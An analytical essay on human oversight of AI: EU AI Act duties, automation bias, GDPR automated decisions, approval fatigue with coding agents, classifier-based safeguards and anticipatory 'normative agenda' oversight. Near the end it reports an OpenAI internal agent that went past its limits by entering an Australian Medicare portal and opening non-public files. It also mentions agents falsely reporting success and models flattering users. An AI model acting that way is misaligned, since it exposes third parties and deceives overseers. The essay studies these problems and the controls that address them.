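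Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The supplier tells caseworkers how the software treats back payments |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Caseworkers learn how often reviewers miss the software's errors |
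| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which income figure led to the refusal |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | A caseworker can pay a claim that the software would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Somebody can halt the recommendations when a fault appears |

The list covers power as well as understanding, but not time. It also assumes that somebody sees an output before it takes effect, which may not be true of AI agents.

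Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name one. An earlier European Parliament opinion referred to experiments on the bias, but the final text only defines it briefly and requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it. This is a modest aim, since people in the tissue experiment followed wrong advice even though they had a fairly accurate idea of how often the AI was wrong.

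Paragraph 5 adds a rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer false matches through. If each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept only 4% when they judge independently, but 20% when the second simply agrees with the first.

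The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. If the system may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers before using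 such a system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people affected by an Annex III system's decisions or recommendations that the system is in use.

The deployer must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Six months could easily be too short for a disputed benefit decision, because a tenant might spend that long on an internal appeal, and the record of what the software recommended could be gone before her case reached a court.

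The phrase "competence, training and authority" comes close to the rule that ability should cover authority and authority should cover responsibility. However, Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Because caseload is a matter of resources, an office could argue that it may set a caseload of 400 claims a day. A tenant could argue that a caseworker without time lacks "the necessary support". The tenant has the better argument, because training and authority are of little use to a caseworker who has no time to open the file.

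### Where a gap can open

The Act explicitly requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. The provider could warn caseworkers on screen not to rely too much on the software. The office could then say that the provider has dealt with automation bias and leave the caseload at 400.

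IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner, reports that many deployers regard the duties as "the vendor's job".

Laux and Ruschemeier propose closing the gap through interpretation. They read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must give overseers the competence and support they need to be aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They also argue that providers must do more than give a notice, because Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". Both readings are plausible, but no court has had to adopt them, and a clearer text would have made them unnecessary.

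A provider can also make overseers trust a system too little. If regulators look only for excessive reliance, the safest design for the provider is one that keeps casting doubt on its own output. Overseers would then reject more correct recommendations, harming the deployer and the people whose cases they got wrong.

Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong decision is not proof of automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts who examine the conditions of oversight. For example, an expert could use the time stamps on decisions to show that a caseworker approved hundreds of refusals in about a minute each, which would be useful evidence against the office.

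For some decisions, there is no agreed right answer against which to check the overseer's judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably think the result shows nothing. She would also have to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

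*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that it is hard to define when oversight is effective enough to comply. This is less of a problem for plain errors of fact, such as the wrong income figure in the benefits case, because an office can test its caseworkers on old claims whose answers it knows.

### The new dates and the weaker duty to train

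Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus has since weakened |
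| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

These dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed linking them to the readiness of the supporting standards, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but they could arrive before the standards are ready.

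The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and suppliers can go on selling new copies under the exemption. If a private employer bought hiring software in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and still had the same design, neither the employer nor the supplier would have to meet the oversight rules. The benefits office, as a public authority, would have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design alone, even where a better interface would help the overseer.

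The Omnibus also changed Article 4, on AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies in particular.

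The change is smaller than it may look, because the old duty was already qualified and, as A&O Shearman notes, the new version is still an obligation. But an office could now comply by offering a course without checking whether anybody learned from it. Article 26 will be stricter, requiring the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. Until December 2027 at the earliest, the weaker duty is the AI Act's only general training duty for these people.

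### When a score counts as the decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

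Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation can have a person sign every decision and claim that the rule doesn't apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It added that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

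The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective protection. The bank, which made the formal decision, could not explain the score. The agency could, but it would not have owed her an explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision. Each met only one part of the tracing condition, as in the example of the autonomous weapon.

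The judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. It is less certain that it covers a recommendation from an office's own software to its own caseworker, although the scope for evasion seems much the same. The threshold for "strongly" is also unclear. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be approving its outputs without checking them, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. An organisation could even try to look independent by telling its reviewers to overturn a few decisions a week, but this would not help anyone.

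The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not define it. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues proposed a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which combines work in law, philosophy, psychology and computer science. They think an overseer needs:

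- *causal power*, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- *epistemic access*, meaning that she can find out what she needs to know about the situation;
- *self-control*, meaning that she can decide what to do and carry it out, which is harder if she is tired or distracted;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do what the role is for, which is to reduce risk.

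Articles 14 and 26 address power and knowledge fairly directly, but they address self-control only through general words such as "support". They do not mention the overseer's intentions.

The EDPS turned these conditions into practical advice. Instead of self-control, it uses the term "agency", which means that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. It assigns most of the work to organisations and providers, because an individual operator can't create these conditions alone.

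To give operators power and knowledge, the EDPS wants systems to detect cases they are not equipped to handle and pass them to a person. One of its examples is benefits software that finds a conflict between income records and what the claimant declared. It also wants systems to show how confident they are and give a clear reason for their output, but warns that a simple explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

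Operators also need stable contracts, reasonable hours and enough time for the kind of judgment they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving, for example, takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. They must also be able to override the system without fearing for their jobs.

Poland's employment service shows why formal authority is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An audit of the software alone would have missed these obstacles.

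The EDPS illustrates fitting intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly, because internal policies and targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. It seems a little unfair to call this a failure of the staff's intentions, since they were doing what their managers measured. An inspector who wants to know whether overseers have fitting intentions should therefore start with their performance targets.

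An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had similar results. According to the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some decided without AI, while others received recommendations from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce discrimination. The overseers were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests.

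The overseers did not necessarily accept everything the AI recommended. They may have rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, or been unable to tell which was fair, since discrimination is hard to see in a single application. In either case, they did not filter out discrimination. A company that wanted fairer decisions would have done better to choose the fairer system than to rely on its staff to correct the other one.

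### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks laws like Article 14 can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the blame tends to fall on the frontline worker instead of the agency leaders who chose the system and the supplier that built it.

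Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision at all. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would need empirical evidence that they could do the job. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

The AI Act only partly matches Green's position. Public bodies will have to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, but a description is not evidence that the measures work. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effectively" would bring the Act closer to Green's position, because they think a requirement for effective oversight is meaningless if nobody checks whether the oversight works.

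Requiring proof that human oversight works before adopting it has drawbacks. A small council might be unable to pay for a trial, and delay hurts people if the existing decisions are worse than the algorithm's. A trial can also overstate how well overseers perform, because they are likely to be more alert during a four-week test than after two years of routine work. Several councils can reduce the cost by sharing one trial of the same software, and repeating the measurements once the system is in use can reduce the overstatement. None of these problems seems a good reason to adopt a safeguard without any evidence that it works.

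More fundamentally, a human does more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other roles, including justifying a decision and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. Article 22 of the GDPR links human intervention with the right to contest a decision. If a tenant can only resubmit her claim to the same software, she cannot reach anyone able to consider her explanation that the money was a back payment. Removing the human for being bad at detecting errors would also take away the right to contest the decision.

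This is a good argument for having a person hear objections, but it does not justify having someone routinely approve every output. Unlike a caseworker who signs 400 recommendations a day, an official who hears an appeal has a specific complaint to investigate, may have new evidence, and could have an hour for it. Green's criticism applies mainly to the caseworker's signature, and an office could drop the signature while keeping the appeal. It would still have to test how well its appeals work. A right to contest is also a poor substitute for accurate first decisions, because many people who receive a wrong decision will never contest it.

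### Designing for fallible overseers

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues for designing institutions to allow for it. He distinguishes *constitutive* oversight, where there is no decision until a person acts, from *corrective* oversight, where the system's decision stands unless a person changes it. A caseworker's signature is an example of the first, and an appeal is an example of the second. The distinction helps in choosing remedies, because people who must act on every case need time and a manageable caseload, while people who correct decisions need a way to learn which ones deserve attention.

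Laux then borrows principles that democracies use to guard against incompetent or dishonest officials. Democracies limit officials' terms, require them to give reasons, assign important decisions to groups, and let courts review the results. In a benefits office, caseworkers could rotate out of the reviewing role before it became routine, and a panel could decide the claims with the most at stake. Since the pairs of students did no better than students working alone, the panel's members should probably record their views separately before discussing them.

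His later proposal with Ruschemeier concerns *harmonised standards*, the technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed to comply with the Act. They want these standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. Standards have the advantage of being easier to update than legislation. However, the research does not support using one technique for every job, and even accountability has had mixed results. A standard would be more useful if it required companies to measure how many errors their overseers catch, and left them to work out how to catch more.

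In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks that most of this debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. She argues that expertise develops through relationships, so good oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system deal with one another, with its developers, and with the people whose cases they decide.

A score that looks certain can discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. She worries that professionals used to such agreement will become less willing to hear criticism from one another. The study's finding is about chatbots and may not hold for software that only produces a risk score. But the advice to protect time for discussing difficult cases is easy to follow and has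 other benefits.

Developers need to study how professionals work as well as interview a few experts, and professionals can help to select data, monitor the system and repair its faults. In the benefits office, this could be as simple as a regular call between the caseworkers and the supplier's engineers. The engineer knows how the software treats back payments, the caseworker knows that tenants often receive them, and the tenant knows that she has just had one. Articles 14 and 26 require the supplier to inform the office and the office to report serious problems, but a caseworker who has noticed three odd refusals in a month may not consider them serious until somebody asks.

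## AI agents: approving each action or setting limits in advance

The AI Act requires that people can override a system's output, which is easiest when the system produces one output and waits. An *AI agent* instead pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as searching for information, running commands and sending messages. Suppose the invented benefits office replaced its software with an agent that took 50 steps on each claim, including requesting wage records, writing to employers and updating the payment system. A caseworker who approved every step on 400 claims in an eight-hour day would have less than a second and a half for each of the 20,000 approvals. Few of the steps would matter much alone, and some harms would come only from many steps together.

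The office could have her approve the steps anyway, or it could decide in advance what the agent may do and check its work afterwards. Programmers already use agents heavily, so much of the evidence on how approval works in practice comes from software work.

### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

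The company also had more active developers by then, so the total tripled. Because the number of reviewers grew by only half, each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

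The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed also roughly tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review. Some approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading.

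This did not obviously damage the software. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and it does not show whether anybody understands the code. If a change that AI both wrote and reviewed fails, the company may have trouble finding a person who meets even the first part of the tracing condition.

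The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the doubling doesn't reliably measure its effect. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The changes in review are company-wide trends with no comparison group, and this company was unusually enthusiastic about AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder pattern across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

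Review is weaker in open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, although these contributors presumably know the code least.

### Clicking "approve"

Many coding agents ask for permission while they work, as well as submitting a pull request when they finish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these permission requests. Most are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

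Anthropic therefore had a research firm test 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) Anthropic gave the same commands to its *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The published totals imply this breakdown:

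| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Having a person approve whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers also got worse with time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

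Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its customers. The comparison does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own company's data might do better. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). However, users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

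People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people will think about a decision that comes before the work starts and covers many steps. A user approving her sixtieth command may not think about it at all, even though the record shows that she authorised it.

Many users have already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. In effect, these users are setting very wide limits in advance. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

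### What agents do to the people supervising them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the usual design of agents makes supervision harder than it has to be. While working on her own task, the user must also follow a fast stream of reasoning text, commands and messages between parts of the system. She often cannot find out why the agent changed its plan, and the agent may report success when it has failed. Under this load, people take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

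Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to agents. The evidence is still thin. They rely on research into other automation, experiments with chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. The testers' decline during a session looks more like fatigue, which a break might cure, than lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to what they describe, but it was inconclusive.

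Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users will then scrutinise even less. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Their paper contains no trial of its own. It collects remedies from earlier research, mostly on other kinds of automation, and adds a few new ones:

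| Remedy | Who would introduce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Developer | Experiments on AI advice found less over-reliance |
| The agent stops before consequential steps and presents related changes together | Developer | Users' frequent rejection of plans is encouraging, but is not a trial |
| Software checks whatever needs no human judgment | Developer | Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers |
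| Supervisors plant known errors and give reviewers a break or retraining if they miss them | Deployer | Planted errors measure vigilance well, but the paper reports no trial of the follow-up with agents |
| Staff regularly work without AI | Deployer | Endoscopists who still did some unaided examinations detected less than before |
| Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks | Deployer | Earlier research on monitoring supports this, but not research on agents |
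| Managers reward scrutiny and drop targets for volume | Deployer | Experiments on accountability had mixed results |
| Software notices when a reviewer stops asking for information, or when the agent's style changes as she tires | Either | New proposals that nobody has tested |

The remedy concerning targets fits the company in He's study well, because the company's official measure of success counted finished pull requests, not how many people had read them. Software that monitors reviewers is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open for longer.

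### A secretary with a written agenda

All these people react to an agent's work. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the philosopher Kevin Baum and his colleagues Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux argue that agents also need oversight in advance. Checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating, while checking overall patterns may be too coarse or too late to prevent harm. They propose that the *principal*, the person the agent acts for, should write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts.

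Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and arranges or declines meetings, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Her agenda would contain four kinds of content, which might look like this:

- *purposes*, such as answering routine messages and protecting her time for research;
- *authorisation boundaries*, such as permission to decline interviews but not to share grant applications;
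- *considerations*, the values the agent should weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students;
- *escalation triggers*, the conditions for handing a decision back to her, such as a request that mentions a complaint.

The agent then works within the agenda, and she regularly checks what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose it declines some meetings each day, always for a decent reason. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the slots. She would never have noticed this from a single refusal. When she reads the week's record, she realises that she assumed students would get priority but never wrote it down, so she adds it. Her commitment to students is one of her distal reasons, and Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way of getting an agent to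 track such reasons.

A fixed list of rules would not be enough. An agent allowed to decline journalists should not decline one who is also the user's old collaborator, and nobody can list all such exceptions beforehand. So the system must store the user's reasons as well as her rules, keep a record that she can realistically check against them, and apply her changes quickly. Developers must also make the agent comply. They can train it to respond to the agenda, restrict its tools, or run it in an isolated environment with alarms.

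The agenda also answers Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that everybody shares. Anyone might have a reason to help students, but she has a duty to help these students because she is their supervisor. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where somebody has an identifiable role.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in an exchange that no one could have predicted from its earlier record. The head of the group had written a sensible agenda and checked the agent's work carefully. She does not deserve blame, but the collaborator can reasonably expect her to explain. Kiener calls this duty *strict moral answerability*. It requires her to explain and respond to the people harmed, whether or not she was at fault, if her role required her to guard against that kind of harm.

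She can justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong but give an excuse. She can also show that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. The question of blame arises only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that she had none because she could not have foreseen this leak. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. She has that opportunity again each time she revises the agenda. This reply is convincing for a leak, because anyone who delegates correspondence knows that leaks happen. It is less convincing for broader types of harm, because almost any accident belongs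 to some type that a person could have guarded against.

Strict answerability would close the gap in moral accountability that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described, because someone would always owe the collaborator an explanation. It does not settle who pays for the damage. The explanation may also disappoint the collaborator if the head of the group cannot find out why the agent acted as it did, though Baum and colleagues insist that the collaborator is still entitled to ask.

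They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail:

| Failure | In the secretary's case | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Specification* | The agenda never mentions that students have priority | The head of the group |
| *Translation* | She writes it down, but the system cannot turn it into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| *Compliance* | The agent has a usable version of the agenda and acts against it | The provider |
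| *Inspection* | She does not read the record, or the record is unreadable | She does if she neglected it, and the provider does if it was unreadable |

More than one party may owe a full answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues think responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, so the provider's responsibility does not reduce the user's. They consider it manageable to decide who should answer first, but it may be harder than they expect, because the user will say that the agent ignored a clear instruction and the provider will say that the instruction was vague. Settling this would require a dated copy of the agenda and a record of what the agent received, and the provider may control both.

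### Luck and paperwork

Two heads of research groups could write the same agenda, with the same omission, and only one of them might meet the case it fails to cover. Critics could object that the proposal turns her bad luck into fault, since her agenda now looks inadequate. Baum and colleagues reply that the proposal changes where luck matters but does not eliminate it. Answerability does not depend on fault, so she must explain herself but does not automatically deserve blame, and she can offer the excuse that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the case.

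The reply is sound in principle, but hindsight could make the missing rule look obvious, as it may have made problems with Autopilot's design look obvious to the Tesla jury. Her defence would be stronger if she could show what similar agendas contained at the time and what her earlier inspections had found.

A more practical objection is that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. An office could copy a standard agenda, tick a box each week to confirm that somebody had inspected the log, and otherwise go on as before. Baum and colleagues answer that an agenda which gives real reasons looks different from one written as a formality, that inspecting patterns of behaviour differs from filing logs, and that the principal remains answerable even if she treated these tasks as formalities. They concede that this makes the illusion easier to identify but does not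 prevent it.

That concession is important because somebody still has to check what the agent does. A regulator could read an excellent agenda and not know whether the agent follows it. The tracking condition suggests a better test, changing a rule to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The office could also plant a case that should be escalated and see whether it reaches a person who reads it.

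The proposal also takes time, and people who use an agent because they are too busy to handle their email may also be too busy to study the agent's record. Baum and colleagues say organisations must treat this time as non-negotiable. They also think current agents do not meet their requirements, so they conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

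In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

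Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Recorded the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | – | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips |
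| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | The minister asked for an urgent meeting |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Officials discussed the incident with OpenAI |

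OpenAI knew about the breach at least 29 days before Services Australia did. During that time, OpenAI could not close the portal, and Services Australia, which could, had no reason to. The autonomous weapon's programmers and commanders had a similar problem. After the email arrived, the agency took more than five days to close the portal, partly because nobody read the message for a day and a half and a weekend followed.

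Having a person approve each action would have been impractical. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and a person working nonstop would need about 32 years to spend one second on each of a billion runs. Control had to come from limits OpenAI set in advance and from inspection afterwards.

The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had told the agent to stay out of non-public systems. If it had not, this was a specification failure; otherwise, the instruction failed in translation or compliance. In either case, the agent could reach a live government website, and nothing stopped it. The inspection failure is clearer, because OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions but took up to 54 days to find the incident in it. The company began looking only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite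 at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

OpenAI both built the agent and used it, so it could not pass the blame to a separate provider. But Baum and colleagues wrote their account for a single human principal and left open how it applies to an institution such as a company, which has to choose who answers for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, appeared instead and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that this was not good enough. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

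By the standard of strict answerability, this answer was reasonable but came far too late. Kwon explained the delay, accepted fault and described changes. But people can demand an explanation only if they know something has happened, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. An agent's principal should therefore have a duty to tell the people affected, as well as to answer when they ask.

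OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. The Australian government is considering making such reports mandatory, which OpenAI supports. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the weeks before anybody read the record. To shorten that earlier delay, Kwon told the inquiry, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. The alarm helped OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, but it did not stop the agent from getting in.
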